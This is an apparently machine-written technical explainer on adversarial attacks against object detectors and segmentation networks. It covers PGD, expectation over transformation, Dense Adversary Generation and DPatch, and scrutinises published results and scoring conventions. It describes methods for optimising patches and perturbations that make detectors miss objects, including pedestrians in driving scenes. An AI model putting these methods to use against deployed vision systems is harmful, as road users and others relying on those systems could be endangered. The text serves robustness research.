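# Adversarial patches and distant perturbations against object detectors

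## How detectors and segmentation networks read an image, and how they are attacked

An object detector is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a list of the objects in it with the position of each. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors to find people and vehicles. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a network's output wrong. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to a small region, whose pixels can usually take any printable value. Many patches against detectors cover part of the object they are meant to hide. Others change pixels elsewhere in the picture, sometimes in a far corner, and the detector still misses the object or gives it the wrong label. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes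 the risk that a printed patch on a wall or roadside billboard might stop a self-driving car's detector from reporting unobstructed pedestrians.

### What the networks output

For each object, a detector returns a rectangle (the bounding box), a category such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmentation network instead labels every pixel with a category, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder may come out as a single region of "person" pixels.

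Both kinds of network usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input and compute a few numbers at each position from the immediate neighbourhood. After many layers, the result is a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one part of the image. The detector designs in the experiments differ in how they use this map.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015) splits detection into two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the feature map, which typically has about 2,400 positions, and evaluates nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position. For every box, it outputs a correction to the outline and a score for how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind. The best candidates become proposals, and 300 per image were enough to reach the reported accuracy. The second stage uses the features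 inside each proposal to assign it a category.

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) removed the proposal stage. Its detector, YOLO, divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. Each cell outputs two boxes with a score for each, plus one set of probabilities for the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. One run of the network therefore produces 98 candidate boxes. Saha and colleagues attacked the successor, YOLOv2, which Redmon and Farhadi introduced in *YOLO9000* (2016). YOLOv2 reduces an image of 416 × 416 pixels to a 13 × 13 grid with five boxes per cell, 845 in all, and each box has its own category probabilities.

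YOLO gives each box an objectness score for whether it contains any object. In training, the target for this score is the overlap between the box and a real object, or zero where there is none. A box's final score for a category is its objectness multiplied by the probability of that category given that an object is present. A box with objectness 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.8 scores 0.72 as a pedestrian. An attacker can change this score by changing either factor. Reducing the pedestrian probability to 0.1 cuts the score to 0.09, even if objectness stays the same.

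YOLOv2 dates from 2016, and results on it do not necessarily hold for later versions. The survey *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) covers the versions up to the tenth, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still counts YOLO among the most widely used detectors for real-time work.

### How distant pixels reach an output

The receptive field of an output is the region of the input image that can influence it. A first-layer filter covers a few pixels. A second-layer filter combines several first-layer results, so it depends on a somewhat wider area, and the area grows with each further layer. In the original YOLO, the last two layers connect every feature to every output, so each box depends on the whole image. YOLOv2 dropped those layers, but Saha and colleagues point out that the network is deep enough that the receptive fields of its final outputs still span the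 image.

This may not hold for every detector. Ren and colleagues report that their proposal stage has a receptive field of 171 pixels when the feature network has five convolutional layers, and 228 pixels when it has thirteen. Both are much smaller than an image several hundred pixels across. A patch 300 pixels from the centre of either receptive field therefore cannot change the scores that the proposal stage computes there, whatever the patch contains.

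R-CNN, the ancestor of Faster R-CNN, ran its network separately on each of about 2,000 proposals, so pixels outside a proposal could not affect its classification. It also took more than 40 seconds per image. Later detectors processed the whole image in one pass, which removed most of that time and let the network use context (information outside an object's bounding box that helps to recognise the object). Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a design between R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, and they attributed this to YOLO's use of the whole image.

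A large receptive field allows a distant pixel to influence a given output, but experiments are needed to determine how strong that influence is and whether an attacker can make it strong enough to matter.

### How researchers score the output

Scoring a detector starts with the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Under the PASCAL VOC rules, a detection is correct if it has the right category and an IoU above 0.5 with a real object's box that no higher-ranked detection has already matched. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

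Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing one threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by moving down a ranking of all boxes of a category by confidence. By convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest precision reached at that recall level or any higher one. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all categories.

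Suppose a test set contains three pedestrians and a detector returns four boxes labeled "pedestrian", three correct and one false. The table gives the AP before and after several changes.

| Change | Boxes, from most to least confident | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct 0.9, correct 0.8, correct 0.7, false 0.3 | 1.00 |
| One pedestrian missed | correct 0.9, correct 0.8, false 0.3 | 0.67 |
| False box becomes confident | false 0.95, correct 0.9, correct 0.8, correct 0.7 | 0.75 |
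| One correct box weakened | correct 0.9, correct 0.8, correct 0.35, false 0.3 | 1.00 |

If the detector misses one of the three pedestrians, precision stays perfect but recall stops at two thirds. If it finds all three but gives a false box the highest confidence, precision is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 after each correct detection, and the convention raises all three values to 3/4, so AP falls by a quarter.

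A fall in mAP alone does not show that a patch has hidden anything, which matters a good deal for attacks from a distance. A patch that produces confident false boxes on top of itself can lower mAP without affecting any other object in the image. Saha and colleagues raised this problem and therefore left false detections at the patch out of their scoring.

The last row of the table shows the opposite risk. AP does not change when the confidence of a correct box drops from 0.7 to 0.35 and the ranking stays the same, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer report that pedestrian. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) observes that AP improves as the threshold approaches zero, so researchers often compute it with a threshold close to zero. Saha and colleagues used 0.005. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) cites a working real-time system that discards all detections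 below 0.8. Published mAP figures can therefore understate how many objects a deployed detector would stop reporting.

Scoring conventions also differ between datasets. On COCO, a larger collection of photographs, the usual score averages AP over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi tested YOLOv2 on COCO and reported, for the same images, a score of 44.0 with the 0.5 requirement and 21.6 with the stricter average.

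The standard score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, the number of pixels the network labels correctly is divided by the number that carry the label in the network's output, the true labelling or both. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all categories. Coarse outlines lower it only modestly. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) shrank true labellings by a factor of eight and enlarged them again, and the result still scored 96.4 out of 100. With a factor of 32, it scored 86.1. A network may therefore miss a small object with little change in mIoU.

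### Computing a perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to compute how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, then changes the pixels to increase it. This attack is white-box because it requires access to the network's parameters and gradients.

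The simplest version takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented it in this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the set of weights, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes, such as those that shift each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a step leaves the permitted region, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that answer and lowers the loss instead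 of raising it.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of small images, so it does not directly show that the same holds for detectors, whose loss sums terms for hundreds of boxes. PGD has nonetheless become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

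A patch needs a different constraint. Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and let $z$ hold the patch's pixels. The attacked image is

$$x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the original image survives unchanged; inside it, $z$ replaces the image entirely. The optimisation changes $z$ alone, and the projection only has to keep each value within the range of valid colours. The attacker gives up subtlety and gets much larger changes in return. Defences that assume a small shift in every pixel do not necessarily help against that.

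### From a single image to a printed sticker

A perturbation computed for one exact image often fails when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with expectation over transformation. At each step the method draws random transformations, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a change in brightness, applies them to the current version of the perturbed image, and follows the average gradient. Formally, it maximises

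$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\right]$$

over perturbed images $x'$, where $T$ is the chosen distribution of transformations, with a penalty for visible differences from the original.

For 1,000 images under random transformations, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes later work that extended the method to Faster R-CNN by also averaging over region proposals.

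The adversarial patches used in detector research go back to *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Others had already altered small regions at a fixed place, for example with printed spectacles against face recognition. Brown and colleagues wanted one patch that would work in any scene, so they averaged over training images and over the patch's position, scale and rotation. This made it a universal patch, one that also works on images outside its training set. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

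The network that Brown and colleagues attacked had to give one label to the whole image. Every part of the image can affect that label, and they argued that their patch determined it by being more salient than any real object. They expected a milder effect on a detector or segmentation network, which would label the patch a toaster but still label the rest of the image as before.

### Where the changed pixels lie

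Testing that expectation requires care in choosing which pixels to change. A whole-image perturbation may change every pixel slightly. Xie and colleagues attacked detectors and segmentation networks this way in 2017. The pixels they changed included those of the objects themselves, although later writers sometimes credit them with distant perturbations. An on-object patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, covers part of its target. If the detector then misses the sign, the change in the sign's own appearance is enough to explain the miss.

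An off-object perturbation does not overlap the object whose prediction it changes. It is also distant if it is not next to the object. For example, a printed board directly below a stop sign is off-object but not distant, while a patch in the corner of the frame may be both. Because the object's own pixels are unchanged, any change in its prediction must come through the surrounding context.

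## Perturbing the whole image: the experiments of Xie and colleagues

An attacker has to change only one label to fool an image classifier, but a detector or segmentation network labels every proposal or pixel separately, so a single perturbation has to change all of those labels at once. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) proposed an algorithm that does this, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). They tested it on Faster R-CNN and on fully convolutional networks (FCNs), an early family of segmentation networks. DAG is a white-box attack that perturbs the whole image.

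### Dense Adversary Generation step by step

DAG begins with a set of targets, which are pixels for a segmentation network and proposals for a detector. Each target has a correct label, and the attacker also assigns it a wrong one. Xie and colleagues chose the wrong labels by shuffling the categories at random for each image so that no category was matched with itself. If the shuffle replaces "dog" with "train", the attack pushes every dog pixel in that image towards "train". They left background targets alone for simplicity, so their main tests tried to relabel objects, not create new ones in empty parts of the scene.

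Let $f_c(X, t)$ be the score that the network gives category $c$ at target $t$ in image $X$, before it converts scores into probabilities. If $l_n$ is the correct label of target $t_n$ and $l'_n$ the wrong one, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score for one target. DAG changes the image to reduce the sum. When a target's term becomes negative, the wrong label outscores the correct one.

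At each iteration $m$, DAG checks which targets the network still classifies correctly. These form the active set $\mathcal{T}_m$, and only they count towards the next change to the image:

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m}\left[\nabla_{X_m} f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla_{X_m} f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n)\right]$$

The attack drops a target from the active set as soon as any category other than the correct one scores highest. The set shrinks quickly, which saves computation and keeps the attack from changing the image for targets that are already misclassified.

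DAG then scales the change so that its largest value is 0.5 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255:

$$r'_m = \frac{0.5}{\lVert r_m \rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

DAG preserves the relative sizes of the gradients, so a pixel whose gradient is a tenth of the largest moves by only 0.05, whereas PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount. The algorithm adds $r'_m$ to the image and repeats until no target is left in the active set, or until it reaches a limit of 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection. The average was 54 iterations for an FCN and 41 for a Faster R-CNN, both built on VGG, a 16-layer classification network. Fewer than 1% of images still had correctly classified targets at the limit.

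Unlike PGD, DAG does not cap the total change to each pixel, so 150 steps of 0.5 could in principle move a pixel value by 75 levels. The actual changes were far smaller. For the VGG-based Faster R-CNN, Xie and colleagues report a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 of one brightness level.

### Why detection needed 3,000 proposals

Choosing targets is simple in segmentation because the pixels stay where they are. In detection, a perturbation can change the proposals as well as their labels. Xie and colleagues found that when they attacked only the usual proposals, the first stage of Faster R-CNN could generate a different set for the perturbed image, and the second stage could still classify the new proposals correctly.

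Xie and colleagues responded by attacking many more boxes. Faster R-CNN normally filters its proposals by non-maximum suppression, which discards a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.70 leaves about 300 proposals per image. They raised it to 0.90, which removed only near-duplicates and left about 3,000. Most of the plausible boxes around an object were then within a few pixels of a box in the larger set, and an error forced on one box tended to carry over to its neighbours. When they varied the threshold, the attack grew stronger as the number of proposals rose, but it also took more iterations.

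Xie and colleagues targeted only those of the 3,000 proposals that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for that object's category. Every target in the detection experiments therefore overlapped an object.

### How far accuracy fell

Xie and colleagues tested segmentation on 736 images and detection on 4,952, all from PASCAL VOC. The networks in the table take their feature layers from the classification networks AlexNet, ZFNet or VGG. The Faster R-CNN versions marked "07" were trained on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, and those marked "0712" on both the 2007 and 2012 editions. Scores are mIoU for the FCNs and mAP for Faster R-CNN.

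| Network | Original images | With shuffled perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 48.04 | 48.04 | 3.98 |
| FCN-VGG | 65.49 | 65.47 | 4.09 |
| FR-ZF-07 | 58.70 | 58.33 | 3.61 |
| FR-ZF-0712 | 61.07 | 60.94 | 1.95 |
| FR-VGG-07 | 69.14 | 68.68 | 5.92 |
| FR-VGG-0712 | 72.07 | 71.97 | 3.36 |

The unshuffled perturbation reduced every network's mAP by more than 90%. Extra training data did not protect the detectors. Both "0712" versions started with a higher mAP than their "07" counterparts but ended with a lower one. The mAP figures do not distinguish missed objects from mislabelled ones. A dog labelled as a train counts as both a missed dog and a false train, and both errors lower the score.

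As a control, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, and averaged the results over three shuffles. Shuffling moves the values without changing them. The largest loss in the table for shuffled perturbations was less than half a point, so noise of the same strength has almost no effect without the right spatial arrangement.

This control shows that the arrangement of the changes matters, but it does not show where in the image the effective changes lie, because shuffling scrambles the changes on the objects and those on the background together.

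### Transfer to other networks

In a black-box attack, an attacker without access to a network's parameters computes a perturbation on a different network and hopes that it transfers. Xie and colleagues tried many pairings of source and target networks. They used DeepLab, a segmentation network, and R-FCN, another proposal-based detector, only as targets. Some versions of these two used ResNet, a much deeper classification network of 50 or 101 layers, in place of VGG.

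| Perturbation computed on | Network tested | Original score | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-ZF-07 | FR-ZF-0712 | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| FR-VGG-07 | FR-VGG-0712 | 72.07 | 48.05 |
| FR-ZF-07 | FR-VGG-07 | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| FR-VGG-07 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 78.06 | 74.79 |
| FCN-VGG | DeepLab, VGG | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN-VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 76.11 | 73.98 |
| FCN-VGG | FR-VGG-07 | 68.88 | 56.33 |

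Transfer was strong between networks of the same architecture, even when they had learned from different photographs. Between Faster R-CNN on ZFNet and Faster R-CNN on VGG it was weak. The feature layers seem to matter more than the task. A perturbation computed on a VGG segmentation network took 12.6 points from a VGG detector, while one computed on a ZFNet detector took only about 3. (The cross-task row uses a separate set of 687 images, which is why the starting score for FR-VGG-07 differs slightly.)

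If a perturbation for one architecture barely affects another, an attacker can add several together, and each will disturb the network it was computed for. Xie and colleagues computed one perturbation for FCN-Alex and another for FCN-VGG, then summed the two. The combined perturbation made the letters "ICCV" appear in FCN-Alex's output and "2017" appear in FCN-VGG's.

Summing perturbations also helped against networks that were not used to generate them. The perturbations from FR-ZF-0712 and FR-VGG-0712 reduced the mAP of R-FCN with ResNet-101 from 78.06 to 74.68 and 72.78 respectively when used alone, and to 67.25 when added together. Shuffling the summed perturbation brought the score back to 77.71. A sum of four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, reduced R-FCN's mAP from 80.20 to 64.52.

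The figure of 64.52 comes from only 110 images covering 20 categories, so it is less certain than the results from 4,952 images. Xie and colleagues describe the combined damage as roughly the total of the separate damages. Applied separately, the four perturbations lowered R-FCN's score by a total of just over 19 points, while their sum lowered it by 15.7. The sum was also larger, with a root-mean-square change of 0.0040 compared with 0.0015 to 0.0030 for single perturbations. Xie and colleagues did not enlarge a single perturbation to the same size for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the size of the change and not from the mix of networks.

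### Other whole-image attacks on segmentation

Two related groups of researchers attacked segmentation networks in the same months. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, looked for a universal perturbation, the whole-image counterpart of a universal patch. They did not assume that one existed, because the receptive fields of different outputs overlap heavily. A change that spoils one output also shifts many others, and the gradients for two pixels can point in opposite directions. Their method eases this conflict much as DAG's active set does. It ignores a pixel once the network gives it the attacker's label with a confidence above 0.75.

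Metzen and colleagues trained their patterns on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from cars, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 levels. On unseen images, one pattern removed the pedestrian label from 92% of the pixels that the network had given it, and left the labels of 86% of the other pixels unchanged. Another made the network output the same street scene, chosen by the attacker, whatever the input, and 91% of the pixel labels matched that scene.

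The fixed-scene pattern also transferred. Metzen and colleagues had computed it on an FCN, and it reduced PSPNet, a more accurate network with a different architecture, from 75.8 to 8.8 mIoU. PSPNet's output did not match the chosen scene, however, and overlapped with it by only 9.5. The 67-point drop is much larger than the 2-point drop that DAG's FCN-VGG perturbation caused in DeepLab with ResNet-101. The datasets and networks differ, but so does the strength of the noise, which was up to 10 levels in every pixel for the fixed-scene pattern and below one level on average for DAG. The weak transfer that Xie and colleagues found may be more a property of very faint perturbations than of whole-image attacks in general.

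The number of steps in an attack also affects how well it transfers. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much of their original score eight segmentation architectures kept under attack. With changes of up to 8 levels, an iterative attack left a ResNet-based DeepLab with 15.5%, while the same perturbed images left two FCNs with 80% and 85%. A single-step attack was weaker on DeepLab, which kept 37.7%, but stronger on the FCNs, which kept about 64% and 66%. DAG takes dozens of steps, so part of its poor transfer between architectures may come from fitting one network too closely.

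Arnab and colleagues found that even a change of scale could defeat the iterative attack. A perturbation computed for DeepLab at half resolution had no measurable effect on the full-resolution version. They also reported that perturbations of at most a quarter of a brightness level lowered every network's score by at least 9%. Rounding the image to whole brightness values would usually erase perturbations this small, so the attack only works if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network.

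They also compared Dilated-Net, another segmentation network, with and without an optional module that gathers context from a wider area of the image. The module made the network more accurate on unaltered Cityscapes images but less robust to both attacks they tested. Relying on context may therefore make a network easier to attack, but the difference in robustness was small, and the perturbation covered the objects as well as their surroundings.

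White-box attacks on segmentation have since become stronger. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects published results in which ten iterations of the CosPGD attack reduced an undefended PSPNet from 76.90 to 0.13 mIoU. An older iterative method reduced it to 4.14. The best countermeasure in that comparison was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. A network trained this way originally scored 75.20 but fell to 34.6 under a combination of attacks with 100 iterations.

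*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) still rates gradient-based methods as the most effective against segmentation and attributes this to the need to consider each pixel individually. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, use the relations between pixels. Their attack starts with the pixels about which the network is least confident and spreads the perturbation to more confident ones, so the spread depends on the network's confidence and not on distance from an object. They report that the attack is stronger than earlier methods and that training on its results makes networks more robust.

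Transfer is still a weakness of these attacks. According to *SegTrans* (2025), white-box methods against segmentation generally transfer poorly from one network to another. It proposes a method that uses partial rather than global information about the scene, and reports strong transfer across four networks. *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025) notes that attacks on segmentation networks that take a point or box from the user do not naturally extend to those that take a written description.

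### Which pixels did the work

DAG sums gradients over all active targets, and each gradient covers the whole receptive field of its target. Pixels outside an object's box therefore change along with those inside it. We cannot tell from the final scores how much the outside pixels contributed.

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row. Pixel 1 fills the box of object A, pixel 3 fills the box of object B, and pixels 2 and 4 are background. The correct label leads the wrong one by 3 points for A and by 5 points for B. The second and third columns of the table show how many points each lead shrinks when a pixel becomes one level brighter. These rates stay constant here, though in a real network they would change from step to step.

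| Pixel | Effect on A's lead | Effect on B's lead | Change in step 1 | Change in step 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (object A) | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 (object B) | −1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.225 |

In step 1 both objects are active. Adding their effects gives 8, 4, 4 and 2 for the four pixels, and DAG scales these so that the largest becomes 0.5. A's lead shrinks by 3.375 and turns negative, while B's lead falls from 5 to 2.125, so only B is still active in step 2. DAG scales B's effects of 2, 2, 5 and 1 to changes of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, which reduce its lead by another 3.4. The network now mislabels both objects, and the attack stops.

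All four pixels have changed, including the two that belong to no object. If we undo every change outside A's box, A is still mislabelled, because pixel 1 alone reduces its lead by 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 points, more than the 3 needed. If we undo every change outside B's box, the network labels B correctly again, because pixel 3 alone reduces its lead by 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 points, less than the 5 needed. Only B needed the changes outside its box to be mislabelled, but a test that records only the final labels gives the same result for both.

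Undoing changes afterwards would not settle the matter either, because an attacker limited to pixel 3 would have kept brightening it, and slightly more than one level would have made the detector mislabel B. To measure the effect that pixels inside or outside a box can have, a researcher has to compute a new perturbation using only those pixels. Xie and colleagues did not run such a test.

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked an FCN on Cityscapes and tried to remove all people from its output. They assigned each person pixel the label of the nearest non-person pixel so that the gap looked natural. With changes of about 10 levels over the whole image, they hid more than 85% of person pixels and preserved more than 97% of the background labels.

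They then kept the noise on the person pixels and deleted it everywhere else. In the example they show, most of the person pixels remained hidden, and Fischer and colleagues concluded that the noise on the people was especially important. Across the dataset, the restricted noise hid fewer person pixels than the full noise when the permitted change was small, but the gap narrowed as the limit rose. The noise elsewhere therefore made some difference in the faintest attacks. Fischer and colleagues did not recompute the noise for the person pixels alone, and they did not try the reverse test, with noise only on the background. Their result supports the view that a whole-image attack works mainly by changing an object's own pixels, but it does not show what an attacker could achieve without changing them.

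### Who should get credit for distant perturbations

A result such as the fall from 69.14 to 5.92 mAP is evidence that a detector is vulnerable when an attacker controls the whole image. Xie and colleagues did not demonstrate distant perturbations. DAG has no mask to limit where it changes pixels, and none of the experiments varied the distance between the changed pixels and an object.

Later papers describe DAG differently. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) correctly places it among methods that perturb the entire image because they do not constrain the perturbation's location. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2018) includes it in a broader group of attacks on either the whole image or the object, without specifying which applies to DAG. *On Physical Adversarial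 Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) lists it among attacks that require someone to manipulate the object itself, for example by placing a patch over it. That description fits the sticker attacks in the same list better than DAG, which uses no patch and changes the rest of the image as well as the object.

None of the three credits Xie and colleagues with changing a prediction from outside the object. That credit belongs to researchers who imposed that restriction. For detectors, they include Li and colleagues, who perturbed small background patches, and Lee and Kolter, whose patch did not have to overlap its targets. Nakka and Salzmann imposed the restriction for segmentation.

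## Digital tests of perturbations placed away from the objects

Brown and colleagues had expected their toaster patch to add a toaster to a detector's output without affecting detection of the other objects. In *AdvDetPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted a toaster patch into a photograph, and Faster R-CNN still recognised the other objects. They attributed this to the thousands of regions that a detector classifies separately, most of which do not contain the patch. They therefore trained a patch directly against a detector.

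### A patch trained to be the only object

Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *DPATCH*, the later workshop version of the same work, gave the attack its current name and applied it to YOLO as well as Faster R-CNN. Their default patch is a square of 40 × 40 pixels in the top-left corner of the image. During training they paste the patch into photographs and give the detector a false answer key, in which the image contains one object and the outline of that object is the outline of the patch. The patch's pixels then change so as to reduce the loss:

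$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L\left(A(x, s, P);\ y_t, B_t\right)\right]$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $P$ into photograph $x$ at position $s$, $B_t$ is the outline of the patch, and $y_t$ is its label in the false ground truth. In a targeted attack, this label is a real category, such as "tv", and the aim is to make the detector report a television at the patch and nothing else. In an untargeted attack, the label is 0, and the aim is only to stop the detector from finding the real objects.

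The paper's formula for the untargeted attack differs from its training procedure. The formula maximises the loss on the true labels and boxes, whereas the procedure treats the patch as the only object, as in the targeted attack. Lee and Kolter later compared their own attack with the procedure, not the formula.

Liu and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC 2007. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 scored 75.10 mAP and YOLO scored 65.70. The last column below is the plain average of the 20 category scores they list.

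| Patch | Detector tested | Reported mAP | Average of category scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Faster R-CNN | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Targeted | Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Trained on YOLO | Faster R-CNN | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Untargeted | YOLO | 0.00 | 3.40 |
| Targeted | YOLO | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN | YOLO | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues write that the untargeted patch reduced both detectors' scores to 0, but the category scores they report average 2.90 and 3.40. Lee and Kolter quote 3.4 for the YOLO test.

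The 0.98 average for the targeted patch seems to be left over from the earlier version, where "sofa" and "plant" both score 0.00 and the category scores do average 0.98. The workshop paper lists 9.09 and 0.16 for those two categories and the same values as before for the other eighteen, so its scores no longer average 0.98. The earlier version also reports 70.01 for the unattacked ResNet-101 detector, while the workshop paper reports that figure for a VGG detector and 75.10 for ResNet-101. The two versions therefore compare nearly identical results after the attack with different baselines, and it is unclear which detector produced those results.

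None of this changes the size of the effect very much. A fall from 65.70 to 3.40 is still a near-total failure.

### Why so many categories score 9.09

Seven of the twenty categories in the untargeted YOLO test score 9.10, and several in the targeted tests score 9.09. The likely reason is an older way of computing average precision. According to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by the organisers of PASCAL VOC, they sampled precision at eleven fixed recall levels until 2009 and have used all data points since 2010. The evaluation library MMEval still applies the eleven-point rule by default to the 2007 edition, the one that Liu and colleagues used. If $p(\tilde{r})$ is the precision at recall $\tilde{r}$, the rule is

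$$\mathrm{AP}_{11} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,1\}}\ \max_{\tilde{r} \ge r}\ p(\tilde{r})$$

Suppose a test set contains 200 sheep, and the detector finds only one of them, with its most confident "sheep" box. Precision is 1 at a recall of 0.005. Precision therefore counts as 1 at the recall level of 0 and as 0 at the ten higher levels, which gives an AP of 1/11, or 9.09%. The area under the full curve would be only 0.5%.

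The same rule accounts for the scores 4.55, 3.03, 2.27, 1.82 and 1.52, which recur in the tables and equal 9.09 divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A category gets 4.55 if recall stays below 0.1 and its best precision is one half, for instance because its first correct box comes second in the ranking. This is an inference from the numbers, but another explanation seems unlikely. veralauee's *DPatch*, a public implementation of the attack, also downloads the 2007 development kit.

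If the inference is right, even 3.40 overstates what YOLO could still detect. The seven categories at 9.10 contribute almost 3.2 of those 3.4 points, and each category's score may come from a single correct box.

Confident false boxes at the patch cannot explain the collapse in the targeted tests either. A false "tv" in the corner lowers the score for televisions but does not affect the ranking of "horse" boxes, so the horses must have lost their correct boxes. The untargeted attack caused more varied errors. In one example, YOLO's box for a bicycle shrank to a dot, and the detector reported a sofa and a person.

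### Location, size and transfer of DPatch

Liu and colleagues describe the effect of DPatch as independent of location. In the earlier version, they support this with a test of a 20 × 20 pixel patch, trained on Faster R-CNN to look like a bike. The patch reduced mAP to 24.72 in the fixed corner position and to 24.79 at random positions, and the category scores were also close. But a patch at a random position may lie on top of an object, beside it or far away, and an average over all positions does not separate these cases. The test therefore shows that an attacker need not choose the corner, but not that distance from the objects makes no difference.

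The choice of target category mattered far more. After 200,000 training iterations each, mAP fell to 0.38 with a "cow" patch and 0.98 with a "tv" patch, but only to 24.72 with a "bike" patch and 33.50 with a "boat" patch. Liu and colleagues suggest that televisions work well because their outline is rectangular, like a proposal, but this does not explain why the cow patch was even stronger.

They enlarged the cow patch from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40 and then 80 × 80 pixels, which lowered mAP from 0.38 to 0.36 and then 0.29. They conclude that larger patches are more effective, but the smallest patch had already removed nearly all of the mAP, leaving little room for a further drop.

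The transfer results are odd. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO to 0.02, which is lower than either patch trained on YOLO itself. Xie and colleagues had found that whole-image perturbations transferred weakly between architectures, and an attack usually works best on the network for which the attacker computed it. (*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) lists DPatch among studies that did not examine transfer, which is a mistake.)

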